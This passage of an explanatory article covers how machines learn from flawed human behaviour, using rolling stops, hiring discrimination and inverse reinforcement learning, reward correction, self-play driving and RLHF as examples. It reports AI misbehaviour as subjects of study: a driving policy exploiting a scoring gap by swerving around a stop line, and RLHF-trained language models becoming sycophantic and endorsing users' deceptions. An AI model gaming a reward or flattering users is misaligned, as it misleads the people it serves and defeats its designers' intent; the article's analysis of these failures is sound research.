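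All the simulated cars also shared a single policy, which the researchers acknowledge averages over different drivers. A simulator built this way might contain too few very aggressive or very timid drivers, even though a car must handle both.

Whether software that acts on someone's behalf should copy that person's attitude to risk depends on its purpose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two people who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another, but have only a 50% chance of getting a table at the better one. One would try for the better restaurant and the other would book the safer choice. A booking assistant meant to represent its user should copy the user's attitude to risk, but if it is meant to be a tool that produces good results, the developer should set that attitude or at least limit it. Copying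 seems harmless for a dinner reservation because, unlike in a car, only the user bears the risk.

Labelling a fault is often better than deleting it, because a developer may want the same recordings for different purposes. A company could label every rolling stop in its data, train its simulated drivers on rolling and full stops in their real proportions, and train its self-driving car only on the full stops.

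## Inferring what people want from flawed behaviour

If nearly every driver rolls through stop signs, a developer will struggle to remove the habit by choosing which drivers a machine copies. But the drivers' aims may be better than their conduct, and the machine could learn those aims instead.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has turned this idea into a general proposal for AI. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* bases the proposal on three principles: a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing people's choices. Russell uses "value" to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise" (a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*). He now prefers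 the word "preferences" because it sounds less like a moral code.

A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want any for itself. Likewise, a machine that learns from people who behave badly "doesn't have to copy the behavior", Russell said in his 2017 TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He also mentioned a player whose move lost the game. The move doesn't mean the player wanted to lose, but Russell accepts that a machine needs "a very complicated model" of human limitations to interpret such behaviour.

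In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes "assistance games", in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at the start what that reward is. The person can teach the robot, and the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to let her switch it off, since she would do so to stop it from acting against her wishes. Whether a machine can work out people's preferences from flawed behaviour is a technical question, separate from the moral question of whether those preferences deserve this much authority.

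### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, is the standard tool for this job. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes three ways to extract a reward function from behaviour. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal and began by characterising every reward function that would make it so. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation s and for every alternative action a,

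Q(s, the action she takes) ≥ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she does a now and then carries on as usual.

Because these conditions are inequalities, many reward functions usually satisfy all of them. A reward of zero for everything always does, since no action is then better than any other. If a reward function satisfies the conditions, doubling every reward gives another that does too, but this is harmless because it does not change which action is best.

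Rewards that agree in the situations the machine has observed but differ elsewhere are a bigger problem. A driver who rolls through an empty crossroads may want to save time or fuel. On a motorway, a car built to save time would drive at the speed limit, while one built to save fuel might drive at 80 km/h. Ng and Russell broke such ties by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the driver's own reward may not have this property.

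### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the ambiguity by looking for a policy that would do about as well as the demonstrator under her own reward function, without having to identify that function. They assumed only that it is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as, in a driving task, which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

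For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it accumulates over time, counting later moments slightly less. Its total reward is then the sum of each feature's total multiplied by that feature's weight. If two policies have the same feature totals, they earn the same reward under any weights, so the machine can match the demonstrator without knowing hers. The method works like this:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
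2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* on Arbital, Christiano describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's attempts so far, which makes the method closely related to adversarial imitation. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it may not be the demonstrator's real one.

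They tested the method on a simulated car that drove along a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The third kept to the right-hand lane but left the road to avoid cars there. The fourth drove beside the road and came back onto it to hit cars. The fifth kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, running into every one in its way.

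| Driving style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Learned policy's time in collision | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced all five driving styles, and the nasty one spent slightly more time in collision than its teacher had. A positive weight on collisions means that the software treated crashing as something to seek. The middle-lane driver crashed as often as the nasty right-lane driver, but its weight on collisions was close to zero, while its weight on staying in the middle lane was 0.81. These weights largely reflect the fact that the middle-lane driver's crashes were a side effect.

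The result is less secure than the table suggests, because Abbeel and Ng chose each final policy by inspecting the candidates, and their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Still, the experiment shows that inferring a reward can separate a driver's aims from the side effects of pursuing them, though it can't tell whether those aims are good. A car that adopted the nasty driver's reward would seek out collisions even in traffic that the driver had never encountered.

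### Choices with random errors

Matching a demonstrator is enough only if her driving is good enough to match. To do better by her own standard, a machine has to assume something about the mistakes she makes. The most common assumption is the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008:

P(behaviour) is proportional to exp(β × R(behaviour)).

R is the reward the behaviour earns, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always does what is best for her. T-REX, the method that learns from rankings, uses the same formula with β set to 1. With two options, the model gives

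P(roll) ÷ P(stop) = exp(β × (reward for rolling − reward for stopping)).

Suppose a hedge at a crossroads hides part of the pavement. Rolling through the stop sign saves time worth 2 units but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a hidden pedestrian, a risk that a full stop removes. If H is the harm of hitting someone, in the same units, rolling is better than stopping by 2 − H ÷ 10,000. A driver who knows the risk, never makes mistakes and still rolls must therefore count the harm as less than 20,000 units.

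Suppose drivers make random errors and 90% of them roll. The odds are 9 to 1, so β × (2 − H ÷ 10,000) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. If β is 10, H is about 17,800, and if β is 2, H is about 9,000. If β is 1, H is about −2,000, which would mean the drivers enjoy hitting people. The same behaviour is consistent with all three values of H, depending on how careless the machine assumes the drivers are.

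Observations from another place can resolve this. At a second crossroads the risk is 2 in 10,000 and half the drivers roll, so they must be indifferent between rolling and stopping. That means 2 × H ÷ 10,000 equals 2, and H is 10,000. Putting this into the equation for the first crossroads gives a β of about 2.2. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved general results of this kind. Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function if people choose roughly as this model assumes, whereas even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not.

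### What the driver believes about the risk

The calculation assumes that drivers know how dangerous the crossroads is, which they probably don't. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a driver who rolled through twice a day would go almost 14 years, on average, before hitting anyone, so experience would do little to correct a mistaken belief.

Suppose drivers put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000. If a driver who never makes random errors rolls, her choice then shows that she values the harm at less than 2,000,000, instead of less than 20,000. If drivers also underestimate the risk a hundredfold at the second crossroads, the same pattern of choices there implies that H is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. A machine cannot distinguish the two cases from the drivers' behaviour. More observations at places where drivers make the same error would only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

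If the harm H is 1,000,000 units, rolling seems sensible to the drivers because they expect to gain 2 units and lose 1. At the true risk, the expected loss is 100 units. A machine given the true risk, and the fact that the drivers underestimate it, should therefore stop, even though nine in ten of the people it learned from rolled. Stopping would serve the drivers' preferences better than their own behaviour does. A machine that treated the drivers as well informed would estimate H at 10,000, calculate an expected loss of 1 unit and roll.

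Researchers could tell some drivers the true risk of not stopping and watch what they do. If the drivers start to stop, they had probably underestimated the risk. If they keep rolling through, they may care less about pedestrians than they claim, they may not believe the figure, or the habit may be too strong to break. Whatever drivers believe about the risk, pedestrians would presumably give the harm more weight than drivers do, because they bear most of it.

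### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this kind of ambiguity is completely general. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. The machine is given only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. To make the task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the machine has her complete policy, which specifies exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her would add no information.

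Any reward at all is compatible with what the machine knows, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward into her actual behaviour. Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the driver, these are:

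- she wants nothing, and her planner makes her roll regardless;
- she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks it;
- she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

The proof starts with the simplest explanation that fits the driver's behaviour. One brief instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns that explanation into the driver's policy, and another turns the policy into any of the three absurd explanations. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the simplest explanation. This holds for any programming language that can express such instructions briefly, as ordinary languages can.

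A similar argument shows that favouring simpler explanations does not even let us distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. A sensible explanation of the driver's behaviour is that she hates the thought of hurting pedestrians but underestimates the risk. Her behaviour would be the same if we reversed the sign of her reward and made her planner pursue the opposite of any reward it receives. She would then want to hurt pedestrians but plan for the opposite of what she wants, and this description takes hardly any more code than the first.

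Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a figure for each. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so an explanation that one person finds sensible contains information about that person as well as the driver.

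The theorem does not rule out inferring preferences in practice. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation alone. One might be that people seldom work systematically against their own wishes. That would exclude the driver who plans backwards, but it would not settle whether an ordinary driver misjudges the risk or cares too little about it. Even with better data, the machine's designers have to supply further assumptions to decide this.

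### Christiano's "easy" problem

Christiano comes to a similar view without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Real machines have far less to work with, but he thinks even this easier problem remains wide open.

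A car that acts on a perfectly accurate model of the driver only copies her. Greater accuracy improves most machine learning models, but to drive better than she does, the car also needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. Predicting her actions cannot test that model, because she could act the same way whether she underestimates the risk or doesn't much care about it. Christiano also suspects that the question of what she wants may have no clear answer. He thinks a principled account of what the human brain optimises, if anyone found one, would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a car to pursue.

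He is more optimistic about narrow tasks, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, rather than designing a city or running a company. His optimism seems justified for choosing a route, because a driver soon finds out if she took a slow one, but less so for rare dangers, where drivers can all make the same mistake for years without noticing.

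### Modelling, learning and asking about mistakes

Some researchers build specific human errors into their models of behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Suppose a woman ignores a doughnut shop at the end of her street and sets off for a salad bar, but gives in and buys a doughnut when she passes another branch of the shop on the way. Researchers whose model allows only random errors might infer that she likes doughnuts and chose an oddly distant shop. If they add temptation to the model, they can explain the whole walk and infer that she wanted the salad.

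At the crossroads, such a model would treat the risk that drivers perceive as another unknown. Their choices depend only on that risk multiplied by the harm, so behaviour alone would still not reveal either figure. But the model shows that evidence about perceived risk is missing, and a survey might supply it. If drivers guess that the risk at the first crossroads is somewhere between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 2,000,000, H is between 500,000 and 2,000,000. At the true risk, the expected harm from rolling is then between 50 and 200 units. The car should stop anywhere in that range, so a machine may not need to know someone's preferences precisely to make the right choice.

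Modelling errors by hand works only for errors that researchers have thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn these errors from data. One approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and trains it to fit the observed behaviour. Another learns the planner from tasks where the researchers already know the person's goal. For example, drivers in a simulator could earn money for saving time and lose it for collisions, which would show how they misjudge risk. But people may behave differently when no real pedestrian is at risk.

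In Shah and colleagues' tests with simulated people, learning the people's errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But learning them required a neural network as an approximate planner, and the accuracy lost in the approximation outweighed the gain. Armstrong and Mindermann call an earlier version of the work a promising first try. The method depends on assumptions like those they consider necessary, such as that people are roughly rational to begin with.

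The most obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. If the driver says she would be horrified to hit someone and had no idea the hedge hid so much of the pavement, most people would accept that she had made a mistake. Russell's assistance games allow for such exchanges. The theorem still applies to speech, because what a person would say is part of her behaviour, so the machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and have some insight into their own wishes. That assumption is modest, though people's answers to questions about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people often overlook their own biases.

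No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how large an error a slightly wrong one causes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out mathematically what kinds of error each standard model can tolerate. They extended the analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluding that even a mild mismatch between the model and the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour with no such mismatch.

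Using the wrong β is harmless if a machine infers every reward from behaviour, because the error scales all the rewards by the same factor and the best action stays the same. It caused trouble at the first crossroads because the time saved had a fixed value of 2, so the error changed the estimated harm but not the estimated benefit. A mistaken belief about risk also distorts the estimated harm without changing the value of time. Developers can check for this by repeating the inference under several plausible models of human error. If the car should stop under all of them, it can safely stop. If the best action depends on the model, the car should ask someone or take the more cautious action.

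### What a recruiter wants

Discrimination in hiring raises the same problem. Suppose a recruiter invites 50 of 100 applicants with white-sounding names but only 40 of 100 with Black-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés. If her choices follow the maximum-entropy model, then

β × (difference in the quality she expects + her dislike) = 0.41,

where 0.41 is the difference between the logarithms of the odds of an invitation for the two groups. Her choices reveal only the sum in brackets.

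Economists distinguish several explanations for such a gap. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes taste-based discrimination, in which employers dislike a group and will accept a worse worker to avoid hiring from it. Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) describes statistical discrimination, in which employers do not dislike the group but judge individuals partly by its average. The recruiter may also believe something false about the group. All three can produce the same 50 and 40 invitations, but a machine that inferred the recruiter's aims and pursued them with better information would behave differently in each case.

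If she holds a false belief about the two groups, she is like the driver at the crossroads. She wants good employees, so a machine with accurate information showing that the groups were equally good would invite them equally often.

If a recruiter relies on an accurate average for each racial group, she has no false belief about the groups to correct, but knowing more about each applicant would change her ratings. Suppose the groups differ by 1 point on some measure of job performance, and she gives the résumé a weight of 0.6 and the group average 0.4. Two identical résumés then get ratings 0.4 points apart. If a work sample let the machine give individual evidence a weight of 0.9, the gap would shrink to 0.1. The machine would still be treating applicants differently because of their race, which American and British employment law forbids employers to do even if the average is accurate.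 The average may also be inaccurate, if it comes from performance ratings by prejudiced managers.

If the recruiter dislikes the group, neither kind of information helps. A machine that served all her preferences would discriminate for her, probably more consistently than she does. Its designers could instead have it pursue the employer's interest in good staff, or exclude such preferences. Russell lists how to treat malicious preferences as an open problem for his approach, and observing the recruiter for longer would not solve it.

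Experiments can partly separate these motives. Researchers could give some recruiters accurate figures about the groups and others a work sample from each applicant. If the figures close the gap, false beliefs were probably the cause. If only the work samples close it, the recruiters were probably relying on averages. If neither does, dislike becomes more likely. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Aislinn Bohren and colleagues warn that researchers who assume recruiters' beliefs are accurate can mistake a false belief for dislike. The motives can also reinforce each other, since someone who dislikes a group may be quick to believe bad things about it.

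Asking the recruiter what she wants is less useful than asking the driver. The driver has little reason to lie about not wanting to hurt anyone, but a recruiter who dislikes a group has good reason to say she cares only about performance, and she may believe it.

A machine can also misread a recruiter because it is wrong about the options she had, a problem Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied in 2021. If a coworker had already removed most of the women from a shortlist, the recruiter's choice of a man is little evidence of her preferences, but a machine that assumes she saw every application may infer that she prefers men.

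Old hiring records, such as the ten years of résumés that Amazon used, seldom show who was on each shortlist or what the recruiters believed. A company can run experiments on its current recruiters, but they may not share the motives of the people who made the earlier decisions.

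## Correcting the copy with rewards and rules

Developers can also let a model copy people, including their faults, and then train out the faults that the developers can name. Most makers of language models do this, and so do some researchers on self-driving cars. Like a grader of video clips, the developer has to say what counts as a fault, but then changes the policy instead of the data.

### Reward minus divergence

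Write π₀ for the copied policy, π for the corrected one and r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s. The usual objective is to find the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s) ÷ π₀(a|s)) over the actions the new policy takes. It is 0 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the copied one seldom took. The number β sets the price of departing from human behaviour. For a single decision, the solution is

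π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) ÷ Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this policy, the reward minus β times the log ratio comes to the same value for every action, so moving probability from one action to another gains nothing. For a series of decisions, the long-run value of each action takes the place of r. With language models, a whole answer can count as one action.

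Suppose the copied policy rolls through a stop sign 90% of the time, and the developer wants to cut that to 1%. The odds of rolling are 9 to 1 and must fall to 1 to 99, so the correction must divide them by 9 × 99, or 891. If a full stop earns 0 points and a rolling stop loses c points, the formula divides the odds by exp(c/β). The penalty c must therefore be β ln 891, or about 6.8β. In this simple case, the penalty has the same effect as keeping only one in 891 of the rolling stops in the training data.

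A more common habit needs only a slightly larger penalty. If 99.9% of drivers rolled, cutting that to 1% would take a penalty of about 11.5β. A reward can therefore correct a fault that nearly everyone shares, as long as someone has recognised it as a fault.

### What a strong or weak tie costs

The tie to human behaviour also restrains the policy when the reward is wrong. Suppose a car earns 10 points for saving time at the junction and loses 20 for crossing the stop line without stopping, so a rolling stop scores −10 and a full stop scores 0. But because of a gap in the scoring software, a car that swerves around the end of the line through the oncoming lane saves time, avoids the penalty and scores 10. Drivers almost never do this, so the copied policy gives it a probability of one in a million.

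| β | Rolls through | Stops fully | Swerves around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 94% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.5 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With a strong tie (β = 10), the car keeps the human fault, while a weak one (β = 0.5) removes the fault but leads the car to adopt a manoeuvre that no sensible driver would attempt. A β of about 2 works fairly well here, but a developer who doesn't know about the gap can't calculate that value in advance. The safest remedy is to close the gap. A weak tie then does no harm at this junction, but it may elsewhere, because the copied policy contains many good habits that the reward leaves out, such as not startling cyclists.

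### Adding a reward to copied driving

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, combined imitation with reward-based training in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward covered only safety. The car lost points when it came within a metre of another object or the road's edge, and lost more the closer it got. They left everything else to imitation, since nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving.

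They tested the policies in simulated ten-second drives and counted a drive as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The table gives the results after training on the tenth of situations that a separate model had rated most dangerous.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
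| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest situations, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all situations, adversarial imitation covered more distance than the combined method and failed slightly less often, though the difference in failures was within the variation between training runs. These results fit the reasoning behind the combined method, which is that a reward adds little in ordinary situations because demonstrations are plentiful, but dangerous situations are rare in the data, so the policy has to learn to handle them from the penalty.

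The reward did not include traffic rules, so the car could learn them only from the drivers' example. In a sample of 40 failures by each policy, the combined policy crashed seven times after encroaching on another lane, and the imitation policy never did. A car trained this way would also copy its drivers' rolling stops at empty junctions, where there is nothing to hit.

The strength of the tie to human driving also depends on how a developer measures it. The usual objective uses a divergence that averages over what the new policy does, but Lu and colleagues added the ordinary cloning loss, which averages over what the drivers did. If the cloning loss has weight λ, cutting rolling stops from 90% to 1% requires a penalty of λ × (0.9 ÷ 0.01 − 0.1 ÷ 0.99), or about 90λ, compared with 6.8β with the usual divergence. The cloning loss protects rare human skills well, but it also makes a shared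 bad habit much harder to remove.

The form of the penalty matters too. Lu and colleagues had fewer failures with a graded penalty than with a fixed one for each accident. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also got closer to human driving when the penalty rose gradually over the last half metre before the road's edge. A graded penalty gives the learner a signal before anything has gone wrong. Even a heavy penalty does not always prevent violations. Acerbo and colleagues gave their lane and distance limits a weight of 1,000, but the car still broke them in three of their artificial test scenarios, where the car in front was driving slowly.

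### Driving without demonstrators

If a reward can correct a policy copied from humans, a developer might be able to train with the reward alone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. In self-play, every road user in the simulator runs on the same neural network, so each learner practises against others that improve as it does. The simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

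The reward encouraged simulated drivers to reach a destination, stay centred in the lane and avoid collisions, and it penalised jerky driving and running red lights or stop signs. Each driver received its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. The engineers could choose a driving style after training by setting the weights.

The policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests, and in a long simulation it drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents. But the tests define good driving differently. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car, while another ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. Training without human demonstrators avoids copying their habits, but engineers still have to decide which behaviour to reward.

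In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the car. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Since give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, they set no penalty for crossing the line at either sign.

On a standard test, the cars often failed to stop at stop signs. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Most of these cars behaved much like drivers who roll through empty junctions, although they had never seen a human drive. A reward for getting somewhere quickly without a crash is enough to produce rolling stops, so a car that makes them did not necessarily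 learn them from people.

The cars also developed a convention of their own. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the painted lines from the cars, only one encounter went differently. Two such cars can cooperate because they share a policy, but human drivers would expect the car on the main road to go first.

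In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of imitation to prevent this. They cloned a policy from 30 minutes of driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. The self-play policy also earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested the cars among simulated road users that repeated recorded human movements.

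With self-play alone, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of the tests. The 30 minutes of human data cut that to 0.7%, and three hours cut it to 0.6%. A leading imitation method caused collisions in 1.6% of tests after learning from 52 days of driving. The tie to human data also made the cars drive more slowly, keep longer gaps and cut in less. An average drive took 64 time steps instead of 38. However, the share of tests in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

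The result suggests that a developer needs far less human driving to teach a car what others expect than to teach it to drive. Half an hour of driving is also short enough for someone to check every stop sign in it. Cornelisse and colleagues were already somewhat selective, using only the recording car's path in each scene because it was usually the best record. They did not measure compliance with stop signs, and their measure of divergence, like the cloning loss, averages over the demonstrated behaviour. If the half hour contained mostly rolling stops, the tie would pull the car strongly towards making them too.

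Other recent systems differ in how much they learn from people. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to give self-play cars a reward for human-like behaviour, because cars that only maximise a reward can become unpredictable to human drivers. *SHRED* (2026) uses no demonstrations and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate rewards for each.

### Crash rates that published rewards would accept

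Writing a good reward is harder than these short lists of terms suggest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the designers rewarded the results they wanted but also included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes or a bonus for steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also penalises a car for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

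In seven of the nine papers where the comparison was possible, the reward gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination than to leaving the car parked.

They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −90, and parking earns 0. Driving then breaks even with parking at nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites an American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. To move the break-even point there, a trip that ends in a crash would have to score about −800,000 instead of −90.

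Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

These figures are the highest crash rates at which driving would still earn more than parking, and the trained cars may have crashed less often. Crashing less still earns more, so training continues to lower the crash rate after driving has become better than parking. If a crash ends the trip, the reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used favours driving until the car crashes in half of its trips, but their best cars caused collisions in fewer than 1% of tests. The danger of penalising crashes too lightly is that when safety conflicts with another goal, such as speed, the car gives up too much safety for a small gain.

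A designer might deliberately keep the crash penalty small, since a car that loses 800,000 points for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. But in all eight cases where researchers described how they had chosen their reward, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method can miss a bad trade-off that the trials didn't test.

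### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

When a reward is a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can always make up for a violation on another. If a rolling stop loses 11 points and each second saved adds 4, a car that would save three seconds scores higher by rolling through. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and engineers rank the rules by importance. The car compares outcomes on the most important rule first, and a lower rule matters only if the outcomes are equal on every rule above it.

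If "stop fully at stop signs" ranks above "save time", no amount of time saved can justify rolling through one. Engineers do not have to decide how many seconds a full stop is worth, and a regulator can read the order. Engineers can also leave the order of some rules open, perhaps for a country's law or local custom to settle. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it.

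Ranking rules in strict order also causes problems. Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, staying on the right side of a solid line second and making progress third. A car that meets a fallen tree would wait behind it until someone removed it, because the rule against crossing the line outranks the rule about making progress. The engineers have to foresee this and write an exception. Risk is harder to handle because every metre of driving carries some chance of a collision. A rule that put the smallest reduction in that chance above everything else would keep the car parked. The collision rule therefore needs a threshold below which a risk counts as zero, and choosing that threshold raises the same question as choosing the penalty for a crash.

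Rules and rewards can also be combined. A car could learn its driving style from people, learn to avoid accidents from a reward, and then use a fixed check to reject any planned manoeuvre that crosses a stop line without a full stop. The check works no matter how many of the human drivers rolled through stop signs. But it depends on the car detecting the sign, and if the check fails, the learned policy still tends to roll through.

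### Training language models on ratings

A language model's developers can't write down a formula for a good answer any more than an engineer can for good driving, so they learn the reward from people. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard version in 2022:

1. Fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote.
2. Have the model give several answers to each request, and ask people to rank them.
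3. Train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
4. Train the language model to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for diverging from the model in step 1.

The third step uses the same formula as T-REX, the method that learned from ranked demonstrations. The reward model learns the preferences of about 40 contractors. It has no other information about whether an answer is true, so if the contractors liked confident or agreeable answers, it gives such answers a higher reward.

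The last step can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that disagrees. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40. If the original model agreed half the time, training with a β of 1 makes it agree 60% of the time, matching the raters. With a β of 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of (60 ÷ 40)¹⁰, or about 58, and the model agrees 98% of the time.

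Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed a set of human ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia explain the mechanism mathematically. Training increases agreement with the user if, among the original model's answers, those that agree tend to earn a higher reward.

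In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the problem in eleven current models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reinforce its sycophancy.

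Better raters would help with factual mistakes, because an expert can penalise an answer that agrees with a false belief. They would help less with personal advice, where the user's account is the only evidence and no rater knows who was at fault. Raters who see one request at a time also can't notice a bias that appears only when responses to different requests are compared, such as the dialect prejudice that survived feedback training.

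### Training on written principles

Developers can instead write down what they want. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train the reward model on these choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness. In the original work, people still rated the answers for helpfulness.

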